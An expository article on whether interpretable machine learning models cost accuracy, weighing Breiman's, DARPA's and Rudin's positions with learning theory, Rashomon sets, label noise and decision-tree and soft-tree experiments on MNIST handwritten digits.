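# The Accuracy Cost of Interpretability, with Evidence from Handwritten-Digit Benchmarks

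## The claimed trade-off and the digit benchmark

In machine learning, a computer fits a mathematical function, called a model, to a set of examples so that it gives useful answers on new cases. Some models are small enough for a person to follow from input to answer, but most modern neural networks are too large for this. They combine thousands to billions of fitted numbers, and nobody can usefully trace how those numbers produce a particular output. Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to build models that people can follow for tasks such as diagnosis, lending and bail, where people want to know how a decision was made.

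Many people in and around the field believe that a model humans can follow will make more mistakes than one they cannot. Others disagree. The debate has continued since at least 2001, in part because the two sides have often meant different things by "a simple model" and have defended claims of different strength. Handwritten digits are a convenient test case because anyone can check the answers by eye and researchers have tried nearly every kind of model on them.

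### The MNIST digits

MNIST is a benchmark of 70,000 grey-scale images, each showing one handwritten digit from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers between 0 and 255. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun, who made the set in 1994, resized each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and then centred it in the larger grid. The digits therefore differ far more in shape and slant than in size or position.

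The handwriting in MNIST comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which collected it to help the Census Bureau compare machine-reading methods. Most of the writers were Census Bureau field staff, and 500 were high-school students in Maryland. NIST at first kept the students' digits for testing, and they were much harder than the employees' digits for the 46 classifiers in an early evaluation, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025). The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and ensured that no writer appears in both the training and test images, so models are tested on the handwriting of people they were not trained on. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the images back to their writers and found that students wrote 5,001 of the 10,000 test digits. Only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999,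 and their neat digits contribute little to the total error.

The remaining 60,000 images are for training. During training, a program runs the model on these images, compares its answers with the correct labels, and adjusts the model's numbers step by step to bring the two closer together. Researchers then run the finished model on the test images, which had no part in the fitting. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong, so an accuracy of 99% means 100 mistakes in 10,000. The test error is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, the chance of a mistake on a fresh image from the same source. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, call this the risk of a classifier h and write it as

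R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y],

where x is a randomly drawn input and y its correct label. Accuracy on the training images would be a poor estimate of it, because a model can do well there by memorizing them.

The usual black-box baseline for images is a convolutional neural network, or CNN. It slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, passes the results through further layers, and ends with ten scores, one per digit. Yadav and Bottou trained several standard models on the MNIST training set, without adding distorted copies of the images, and measured these errors:

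| Model | How it works | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Majority label of the three most similar training images | 2.95% | 295 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 161 |
| Support vector machine | Curved boundaries between the digit classes | 1.47% | 147 |
| LeNet-5 | Small CNN from the 1990s | 0.82% | 82 |
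| ResNet-18 | Modern CNN | 0.41% | 41 |
| VGG-11 | Modern CNN | 0.37% | 37 |

An ordinary modern CNN reaches about 99.6% accuracy. The best entry in the comparison reached 99.76% by combining three networks and training on extra distorted images.

On such figures, MNIST "can be considered as solved", in the words of the thesis *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Researchers still use it mainly because it is quick. The same thesis reports that training a deep network for more than 50 passes over the data usually takes a few minutes on a single graphics card. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) adds that MNIST gives researchers a shared basis for reproducible comparisons, but that its data are fixed and uniform and reveal little about how a model would handle anything more complex.

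People recognize essentially all MNIST digits, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so nearly every error comes from the model rather than an unreadable image. MNIST also leaves little room to improve on VGG-11. An interpretable model can fall far below VGG-11's accuracy but can exceed it by at most 0.37 percentage points.

### One digit, several kinds of model

A handwritten 4 with an almost closed top looks a little like a 9. If a model labels a test image of such a 4 as a 9, someone may want to know why.

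A black-box model here means one whose computation is too large or complicated for a person to follow. Someone could print out every multiplication a CNN used to reach an answer and still not understand the answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, however simple they are. Secrecy is a separate problem that needs a different remedy, and it doesn't affect accuracy.

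An interpretable, or transparent, model is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches its outputs. A small decision tree is the standard example. It checks whether one pixel, say near the top of the image, is dark, then checks another pixel that depends on the first result, and assigns a label after perhaps five checks. The person with the puzzling 4 can find the check that sent it down the branch for 9.

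A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a black box's output after it has been produced. For the 4, this might be a heat map that colours the pixels with the most influence on the score for 9. Much of the appeal is that the CNN does not change, so its accuracy stays the same. However, the explanation may not match the CNN's computation. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the heat map supporting "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". Such a map shows which parts of an image influence a score, but not how the network uses them. The heat maps for 9 and 4 could likewise highlight the same pen strokes.

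A decomposed model is a network made of parts that researchers can examine separately. Researchers either rewrite an existing network in this form or train one to have it. One part might respond to a closed loop in the upper half of the image and another to a long vertical stroke. On the awkward 4, an observer could find that the loop part had responded to a loop that was not quite closed. It may still be hard to follow how the parts work together.

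These kinds of model also differ in how much of their working a person can follow. Local interpretability means a person can follow how the model handles one input, such as this 4, and global interpretability means they can follow how it behaves on all inputs. A decision tree with 2,000 endpoints is locally interpretable because a person can retrace a single path of a dozen questions, but it has little global interpretability because the whole tree is too large to keep in mind. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, calling a model fully interpretable if people can understand its full calculation, and partially interpretable if they can understand only some of the calculation, or the predictions but not the model.

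The accuracy cost is then a subtraction:

accuracy cost = test accuracy of the best available black-box model − test accuracy of the interpretable model,

with both models facing the same task and the same data. The nearest-neighbour method from the table can serve as an illustration. It is readable at least locally, because a person can look at the three training images that decided the label. Its accuracy is 97.05%, against 99.63% for VGG-11, which makes a cost of 2.58 percentage points. Measured against LeNet-5, the cost would be only 2.13 points. A figure for the accuracy cost therefore means little until one knows which black box stood on the other side. It can also be negative, if the interpretable model wins.

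### Breiman, DARPA and Rudin

The best-known claim of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped invent the random forest and CART, the standard algorithm for growing decision trees. Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction. He gave a single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which grows 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

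Breiman supported his grades by comparing single CART trees with forests on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. One set contained handwritten digits from ZIP codes, in images of 16 by 16 pixels, and was older and smaller than MNIST. The single tree got 17.1% of the test digits wrong and the forest 6.2%. A neural network tailored to the task got 5.1% wrong, and a support vector machine 4.1%. By the definition above, the tree's accuracy cost was 13 percentage points. On a diabetes data set, however, the tree's error was 25.3% and the forest's 24.2%. Breiman's table thus suggests that the size of the accuracy cost depends heavily on the task. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

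The best-known picture of the claimed trade-off is a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. The chart plots learning performance against explainability. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, decision trees as the most explainable and least accurate, and other methods scattered between them. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, their 2019 account of the work, Gunning and Aha wrote of "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability and called the chart "notional". DARPA's slides for industry also mark the explainability axis "(notional)".

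The chart did not come from an experiment. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that its axes have no units and that it is unclear which algorithms on which data could have generated it. She also asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. The chart is not evidence of a trade-off. DARPA used it to motivate research and did not present it as a measurement. A second version adds a region for new methods that would be more explainable while keeping performance high, so DARPA evidently thought the tension could be eased.

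Rudin's position has become the standard statement of the opposing view, that a *necessary* trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a "myth". Where the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past arrests, Rudin found that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well once the data are sensibly prepared. The main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again, so interpretability raised accuracy. Rudin allowed that some application might need a complete black box but reported never having met one. That experience came from health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where data are usually tabular.

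### What counts as simple

Part of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, revisited the 2001 paper and concluded that Breiman had probably counted only linear models and CART trees. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so if age is an input, each additional year must change the predicted risk by the same amount. A generalized additive model, or GAM, also adds up one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve, so the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off. Rudin counts both GAMs and small trees as simple if they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

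The trees also differ. CART chooses its questions one at a time by a rule of thumb and then prunes the result, without searching for the best tree of a given size. Newer algorithms do search for it, and they finish within seconds or minutes even on large data sets. Rudin argues that when Breiman gave trees a B for prediction, he was grading CART, which may have missed a more accurate tree that was just as readable. This is a fair correction to Breiman's reasoning, but it does not by itself establish how much better the best small tree would have done on the ZIP code digits.

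For images, Rudin's side also changes what it means by "interpretable". A tree or GAM over pixels would be odd to read, and Rudin and colleagues ask whether anybody would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. For such data they recommend neural networks with some readable structure, such as those that compare an image with known cases, and they maintain that these lose no accuracy. That may well be right for these partially interpretable models, but it does not carry over to models whose whole calculation a person can follow. In the same survey, they concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be sparse, especially when it has to be extremely small.

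There is no agreed boundary between interpretable and uninterpretable models. Breiman gave random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, an F for interpretability, but *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) places such ensembles on the interpretable side of its chart.

### Always, usually, or somewhere

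People who speak of "the trade-off" may mean that interpretable models always lose accuracy, that they usually do, or that there is at least one task on which they must. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Interpretability does not always reduce accuracy. Rudin gives a counterexample from the New York project, where boosting and support vector machines, both black-box methods, did not improve on logistic regression, a linear model. Hardly any careful author claims that the trade-off always holds. Breiman wrote that accuracy "generally" requires more complex methods, and Gunning and Aha wrote that the best performers are "often" the least explainable.

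The serious dispute, still open in 2026, is over how often interpretability reduces accuracy, and the answer depends on which tasks and interpretable models are counted. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, treats it as "well-known that interpretability comes at a cost". It found that a system that settled 93.5% of cases by interpretable rules had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, a black-box model made of many decision trees. By contrast, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, describe the existence of the trade-off as "contentious". Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, report the same division among physicists and note that an interpretable model that matches a black box takes a good deal of specialist work to set up. A research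 team without that expertise may see a loss of accuracy that a better-equipped team would avoid.

The claim that interpretable models must lose accuracy on some task is compatible with almost everything Rudin has written. It is also the hardest claim to establish by experiment. Breiman's 17.1% shows that CART did not find a good interpretable model for digits on that data, but it does not establish whether one existed. Gambhir and colleagues describe what they call a "fundamental" cost of interpretable models in expressivity, the range of functions that a model can approximate. This limit reduces accuracy only if the task requires a function outside the range of interpretable models. Whether distinguishing 4s from 9s requires such a function depends on what every possible interpretable model could do, including those that nobody has yet trained.

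## When theory predicts a cost

Nobody can train every possible interpretable model to check whether one distinguishes 4s from 9s as well as a CNN does. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well fitted models perform on new cases, partly addresses this problem because its results apply to whole classes of models. These results do not settle the question for digits, but they give conditions under which restricting the choice to interpretable models should lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it.

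### Interpretability as a restriction

Dziugaite and colleagues began a formal study of the trade-off without defining interpretability, because there is no agreed definition. Let H be the set of all classifiers that a learner might choose, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Suppose someone has judged whether each classifier is interpretable, and let H_I be the set of those judged interpretable. Requiring interpretability then means choosing from H_I instead of H. The judgement can depend on the task and on who has to read the model. For example, H_I might contain only the decision trees below a certain depth, or only the networks whose heat maps a panel of people would find sensible. However, the judges must not use the training examples, or the results no longer apply.

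The learner picks whichever classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If ĥ is the pick from H, and R is the chance of a mistake on a new case, then

R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R*(H)],

where R*(H) is the lowest error of any classifier in H. This best-in-class error does not depend on the training data. The part in brackets is the estimation error, the extra mistakes that come from having to choose on the strength of a limited sample.

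A restriction tends to push the two parts in opposite directions. Every member of H_I also belongs to H, so the best-in-class error can only stay the same or rise. The estimation error tends to fall, because a smaller class contains fewer classifiers that fit the training examples by luck. A standard bound makes it at most proportional to √(d/m) when d is large, where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of H_I is never larger than that of H. The accuracy cost of interpretability is therefore

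accuracy cost = rise in best-in-class error − fall in estimation error.

An invented example shows how the balance can tip:

| | Best-in-class error | Estimation error, little data | Total error, little data | Estimation error, much data | Total error, much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1% | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Interpretable model | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

With little data, the interpretable model is 1 percentage point more accurate than the black box, so its accuracy cost is −1. With much data, it is 1.9 points less accurate, although the task and the two model classes are the same. The two models are equally accurate when the black box's disadvantage in estimation error has shrunk from 3 points to 2, the difference between the best-in-class errors.

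Dziugaite and colleagues reason that if the training examples far outnumber the VC dimension of H, both estimation errors are small and the difference in accuracy depends mainly on the best-in-class errors. Requiring interpretability then reduces accuracy if the best interpretable classifier is clearly worse than the best classifier overall, but there is no visible trade-off if it is nearly as good. With a moderate amount of data, the restriction may reduce estimation error enough to offset the higher best-in-class error. They conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur, so reports that seem to conflict may be compatible. For example, Breiman's digit trees and Rudin's power-grid models can both be good evidence about their own tasks.

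The square-root bound can exaggerate how much restricting a class reduces estimation error. The bound covers the worst case, and a class with a very large VC dimension can behave like a much smaller one on the data of a real task. It also overstates the error for classes that contain a nearly perfect classifier, where estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m). Here C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of training examples. With 60,000 training examples, and ignoring constants, a black-box class with a capacity of 600 and a nearly perfect member would have an estimation error of about 600/60,000, or 1%. An interpretable class with a capacity of only 6 but no nearly perfect member would have an error of about √(6/60,000), also 1%, so cutting capacity a hundredfold would not have reduced the estimation error.

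### Many good models

The decomposition doesn't determine how much less accurate the best interpretable model is than the best model overall. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) restates this question in terms of the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If at least one model in the set is interpretable, choosing it raises error by no more than that margin. The increase must be larger only if none of them is interpretable.

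The usual name for the set of accurate models is the Rashomon set. It goes back to Breiman, who borrowed the title of Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime, for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a class of models F and a margin θ as

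Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ,

where L is the average loss, such as the error rate, on the training data. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set.

If a large share of a model class is good, some of the good models may well be simple. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a class of 100,000 models, from which the "simple" ones are drawn at random. If 1% of the class is good, a draw of 526 models is enough to give at least a 99% probability that the best simple model performs close to the best model in the class. If only 0.1% is good, the draw has to contain 5,156 models. The example is artificial, as they acknowledge. A decision tree with five leaves is not a random pick from the set of all classifiers, and simple models could all lie far from the good ones.

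Their main argument therefore makes an assumption about where the simple models lie. Think of each model in the complex class as a point in space. In the easiest version, the distance between two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they disagree. The argument then has four steps:

1. Collect the Rashomon set of the complex class.
2. Assume that every model in it has a simple model within some small distance δ.
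3. Pack the Rashomon set with as many balls of radius δ as will fit without overlapping. A ball consists of all the models within δ of its centre.
4. Each ball contains a simple model, by the assumption in step 2. That model is accurate, because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. The balls do not overlap, so the simple models are all different.

The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple and accurate models as the number of balls that fit inside it. The theorem also requires a smooth loss, meaning that a small change in a model changes its loss only slightly. Error rate meets this requirement under the distance used here, because two classifiers that disagree on 1% of inputs have error rates that differ by at most 1 percentage point.

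The argument depends mainly on the closeness assumption in step 2. Suppose the best complex model has an error of 20% and the margin is 2 points. A simple model that disagrees with it on at most 2% of inputs has an error of at most 22%, and so belongs to the Rashomon set. Closeness alone therefore guarantees one accurate simple model. A larger Rashomon set contains more of them. It also has room for wider balls, so a simple class that approximates the complex one less closely would still contain an accurate model.

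Without closeness, a Rashomon set can be huge and contain no simple model. For example, a lamp might be on when exactly one of two switches is up, with all four switch settings equally common. Many neural networks predict the lamp's state perfectly, but every linear classifier gets at least one setting wrong, an error of 25% or more. A decision tree with four leaves makes no mistakes, so whether the set contains a simple model also depends on which models count as simple.

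Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied closeness for decision trees and a fixed yes-or-no target with no noise. They proved that, if the questions a tree may ask are themselves simple enough, only three situations are possible:

- For some distribution of the data, no tree comes as close to the target as one might wish.
- Trees can come as close as one likes, but no limit on their depth holds for all distributions.
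- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every desired accuracy.

In their example, points inside a ball are labelled "yes" and points outside it are labelled "no". Trees that use only one coordinate fail at any depth, because they cannot separate points that differ only in the other coordinates. Trees that can split space along any plane succeed, but they are likely to need more splits as the data get closer to the ball's surface. If there is an empty gap around the ball, a flat-faced solid can enclose the ball with its surface inside the gap, so a tree of limited depth can classify every point correctly. The depth limit depends on the number of dimensions and the width of the gap, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is low enough for a person to read the tree.

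Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the closeness assumption reasonable for tabular data. They argue that shallow trees imitate deeper ones fairly well and that trees in general can approximate almost any function. The first point is plausible where the deeper trees mostly add detail that does not hold up on new data. The second is weaker than it looks, because a tree that approximates a complicated function may need thousands of leaves.

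Semenova and colleagues concede that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several quite different methods reach similar accuracy on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model is worth searching for. This is sensible advice about where to look, but it can mislead. On the task with the two switches, neural networks, random forests and support vector machines with curved boundaries could all reach 100% accuracy, but no linear model would do well.

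The size of the Rashomon set is also a poor guide to its variety, because a large set can consist mostly of near-copies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks while varying one source of randomness at a time. Random starting weights often produced smaller sets whose members disagreed more about individual cases, while shuffling the order of the training data tended to produce larger sets of more similar networks. The experiment used only ordinary networks, so it did not test whether large sets contain simple models.

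### From noisy labels to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that label noise explains why so many real datasets have large Rashomon sets. Label noise is the randomness in the correct answer that remains even when the whole input is known. For example, two people may submit identical loan applications, and only one of them may later lose a job and default.

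A short calculation shows what noise does to a comparison between models. Take a task with two classes and flip each label with probability r, where r is below one half. Let e be a model's error on the original labels. The model now counts as wrong if it was wrong and the label stayed the same, which has probability e(1 − r), or if it was right and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − e)r. Adding these gives

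measured error = r + (1 − 2r)e.

The measured difference in error rate between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2r. Suppose a black box has a true error of 5% and an interpretable model 7%. At r = 0.3 their measured errors are 32% and 32.8%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. On a test set of 1,000 cases, each measured error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which makes such a gap hard to detect.

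The same factor enlarges the Rashomon set. Without noise, a model that disagrees with the best one on 2% of inputs can be up to 2 points worse. At r = 0.3, a model can disagree on 5% of inputs and still be at most 2 points worse, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. With a margin of 2 points, a simple class therefore only needs a model that disagrees with the best complex one on at most 5% of inputs, instead of 2%.

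Semenova and colleagues argue that noise leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's losses vary more from case to case. For the black box above, the variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.22. Training error then becomes a less reliable guide to the error on new cases, and they prove a bound on the gap between the two errors that grows with this variance. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data notices the problem and switches to a simpler class. To simulate this, they added noise to four real datasets and chose the depth of a CART tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. The chosen trees became shallower as the noise increased.

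The last step is that good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. As trees grow deeper, the number of bad trees rises much faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this under certain assumptions about the input variables and the leaves, and they found the same pattern in trees and linear models across 19 datasets. When good models make up a large share of a class, the packing argument suggests that an even simpler model may do as well.

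In this account the analyst gives up no accuracy, because the simpler class does better on held-out data. But the comparison is between simpler and more complex versions of the same kind of model. A random forest reduces variance by averaging many trees, which does not necessarily make it readable. Showing that a shallower CART tree beats a deeper one therefore does not establish that a readable model matches the best black box, which requires direct comparisons. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, without tight theoretical bounds.

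Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, worked out how much simplification to expect. Many algorithms for readable models minimize the error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as each leaf of a tree. By the formula above, noise multiplies the part of the error that depends on the model by 1 − 2r and leaves the penalty alone. Dividing through by 1 − 2r shows that the best model on noisy data is the one that would be best on clean data with a penalty of

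λ / (1 − 2r).

At r = 0.3 the penalty is 2.5 times as large, so a leaf that had to remove 0.4 points of error to be kept on clean data now has to remove a full point. Boner and colleagues tested this on four datasets about reoffending and four about credit. As the noise rose from 0 to 30%, the best trees lost leaves roughly as the formula predicts, while accuracy on the cleaner test data stayed fairly stable. The result assumes that every label is equally likely to flip and that the learner minimizes the average over all possible draws of the noise. With a small dataset and a single draw, the best tree may look different.

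Whether the smaller gap is the real one depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcomes themselves are random, as with whether a borrower will repay, the task is to predict what will happen, and the accuracy cost really is 0.8 points. If the noise comes from clerks mistyping labels, the interpretable model still gets 2 points more of the cases wrong, and the faulty test labels make the gap look smaller. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that put label noise in real datasets between 8% and 38.5%, and they suspect that clerical errors account for part of it. To the extent that they do, the argument explains why people fail to notice an accuracy cost that still exists.

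### Loans and digits

Rudin considers noisy and non-noisy problems so different that they amount to two unnamed subfields of machine learning. The input determines the answer in a non-noisy problem, such as recognizing whether a picture contains a chair, but not in a noisy one, such as predicting loan default or reoffending. Complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which Rudin counts as non-noisy, but have made little difference to many noisy problems. In Rudin's view, researchers who worked on one kind of problem drew conclusions about the other.

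Rudin repeated the point about noisy data in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Rudin said that the data for many decisions about loans, criminal risk and health care are too noisy to support a very complex model, and that this uncertainty makes simple and complex models hard to tell apart. *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, the abstract of a talk by Rudin, goes further and describes many cases in which added complexity "simply cannot work".

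Noise of this kind shrinks an accuracy gap but doesn't close it, because the factor 1 − 2r reaches zero only when the labels are purely random. A gap of 0.8 percentage points may be undetectable in a test of 1,000 cases, but it means 8,000 more mistakes over a million loan decisions. Rudin's stronger conclusion, that noisy outcomes remove the trade-off, also requires the simple class of models to come close to the complex one. That may often be true of tabular data, but only comparisons on actual datasets can show it.

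Handwritten digits fall on the side of Rudin's line where the noise argument helps least. People can read nearly all the MNIST images, so r is close to zero and a gap of 2 points in true error shows up as 2 points. The argument from scarce data doesn't help much either, because VGG-11's total error on the test images is only 0.37%. Its estimation error can hardly be larger than that, so restricting the model can reduce it only slightly. The remaining source of a gap is the difference in best-in-class error, which depends on the kind of interpretable model.

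It does not follow that every interpretable model will lose accuracy on digits. Rudin and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that MNIST has a large Rashomon set for another reason, which is that its classes lie far apart, so almost any method performs well. But how large the set looks depends on the margin. If test error is used in place of training loss, all six of the standard models that Yadav and Bottou compared are within 3 points of VGG-11, but only the three CNNs are within 1 point. A small difference in percentage points can still mean much more work for anyone who has to correct the mistakes, since nearest neighbours, with an error of 2.95%, makes eight times as many as VGG-11.

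Networks with far more parameters than they need can also have large Rashomon sets, even without noise. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that such networks can reach the same training performance with different internal workings, and proposes narrowing the choice during training to those that people can interpret. For images, the same reasoning gives some hope of a partly readable network that loses little accuracy, but no reason to expect the same of a small tree over pixels.

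The absence of noise also matters when one model is trained to imitate another. Suppose a bank has chosen a black box for loan decisions and wants a simple model that imitates it. Loan defaults are noisy, but the black box always gives the same output for the same application, so the imitation task has no label noise. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between how simple the imitation is and how closely it matches the black box, even where a simple model trained on the actual defaults would predict them as well as the black box does.

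### What the theory leaves out

Noise depends partly on what people choose to measure. A lender who knows only an applicant's income faces more randomness than one who can also see recent bank statements. Better inputs make a task less noisy, and a complex model might then be more accurate than a simple one. Boner and colleagues reply that forecasts of reoffending cover two or three years, which leaves time for many chance events, and that it is more realistic to expect future data to resemble today's. This reply is persuasive for forecasts over years, but less so for a prediction a few minutes ahead from detailed sensor readings.

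The theory also compares models on a fixed dataset, so its decomposition has no term for gains from correcting the data, such as those in Rudin's power-grid project. Fazelpour argues more broadly that a less accurate model does not always lead to less accurate decisions, because people and organizations stand between the model and the decision. The loss of accuracy that the theory predicts is therefore only one factor in the comparison. Dziugaite and colleagues note that their yes-or-no judgement of whole classifiers leaves out local interpretability and disagreement between readers.

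Finally, an accurate interpretable model may exist but take too long to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules that output "yes" if every condition on at least one of three lists is met. A lender might flag an application if income is low and debt is high, or if either of two other such combinations applies. People can read a rule like this, but if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no fast algorithm can reliably find an accurate one, even when some rule of this form fits the data perfectly.

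The task becomes manageable if the learner may write the rule in a different form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of requirements that must all hold, each of which is met when at least one of three conditions is true. A fast algorithm can learn the rule in this form. With 20 inputs that can each be yes or no, there are 40 possible conditions and so 40³ = 64,000 possible requirements. The learner can get the answers right, but its rule may be too long for anyone to read.

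This is a worst case, and real problems are often easier. Rudin and colleagues report that, on a loan dataset with 23 variables, a modern search algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree about as accurate as the best black boxes. The search is much larger for images. A digit of 784 black or white pixels has nearly four billion possible three-part requirements.

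## Digit experiments with trees, rules and linear models

*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) compared a single decision tree, XGBoost and a CNN on 25,000 randomly chosen MNIST images, using 20,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The tree's accuracy was 0.80, XGBoost's 0.96 and the CNN's 0.98. The tree was therefore about 18 percentage points less accurate than the CNN, which amounts to some 900 more mistakes on the test images. Other readable models have come within about half a percentage point of a good CNN, but many of the most accurate ones are too large for anyone to read in full.

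### One tree over pixels

The tree did worst on digits that share shapes with others. It labelled 92% of the 1s correctly but only 68% of the 3s, and 32% of the images it labelled as 4s were other digits. The same stroke falls on different pixels in different people's handwriting, which affects a tree that tests single pixels more than a CNN that slides filters across the image. Lin and Fukuyama measured how much each pixel contributed to the predictions and found that the most important pixels differed among the three models.

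XGBoost also tests single pixels, but it adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Its 96% accuracy suggests that tests on single pixels can extract most of the necessary information, and that one tree cannot combine enough of them.

The accuracy gap between a single tree and XGBoost, which was 16 points on digits, shrank to 1 point when Lin and Fukuyama used the same kinds of model to classify patients as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's. With 39 measurements per patient, the tree's accuracy was 0.92 and XGBoost's was 0.93. A neural network scored 0.91, but it could not handle missing values and so used only 737 of the 2,422 patients.

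### Soft trees trained by a network

An early attempt to build a better tree for digits changed the tests at its nodes. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every node look at the whole image and send it left or right with some probability. Their soft decision tree works as follows:

1. Each node i has a filter w_i, which holds one weight per pixel, and a constant b_i. The node multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into the probability of going right, p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes the node more decisive.
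2. The path probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities of all the turns that lead to it. If an image goes right with probability 0.9 and then left with probability 0.8, the path so far has a probability of 0.72.
3. Each leaf has a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. The tree learns them during training, and they do not change with the image.
4. The tree's output is the set of probabilities at the leaf with the highest path probability.

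A tree of depth 8 has 255 nodes and 256 leaves, but to understand one answer, a person needs to look at only the eight filters on the winning path. Some filters are easy to interpret. In a tree of depth 4, one node only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detected ink in the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8.

Unlike CART, gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves of a soft tree together. Training tended to stall when a node sent almost every image down the same branch, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. They weakened the penalty at lower levels, where an uneven split may be right.

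A soft tree of depth 8 trained on the correct labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy on the MNIST test images, while a CNN with two convolutional layers reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton then used distillation, which means training one model on the output probabilities of another. An awkwardly written 4 has the label "4", but a CNN might give it a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 28% chance of being a 9. These probabilities show which shapes resemble each other. A soft tree trained on a combination of the labels and the CNN's probabilities reached 96.76%.

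Distillation probably helped because the lower nodes of a tree get little training data. If 60,000 training images divide evenly, each node on the lowest level of a depth-8 tree receives about 470, so it can easily overfit. Distillation reduced the accuracy gap from 4.76 points to 2.45, which means nearly half of the original gap came from how the tree was trained rather than from a limit on what a soft tree can express. Better training can therefore narrow the gap without making the model harder to read.

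The tree could instead average the probabilities at all 256 leaves, weighting each leaf by its path probability. Frosst and Hinton found that this made the tree only marginally more accurate, as expected if most nodes are decisive. If every node on the best path gives its branch a probability of 0.99, the path has a probability of 0.99⁸, or 92%, and the other leaves can rarely change the answer. But averaging increases the explanation from eight filters to 255, because every node now affects the result. Frosst and Hinton therefore used only the single best leaf.

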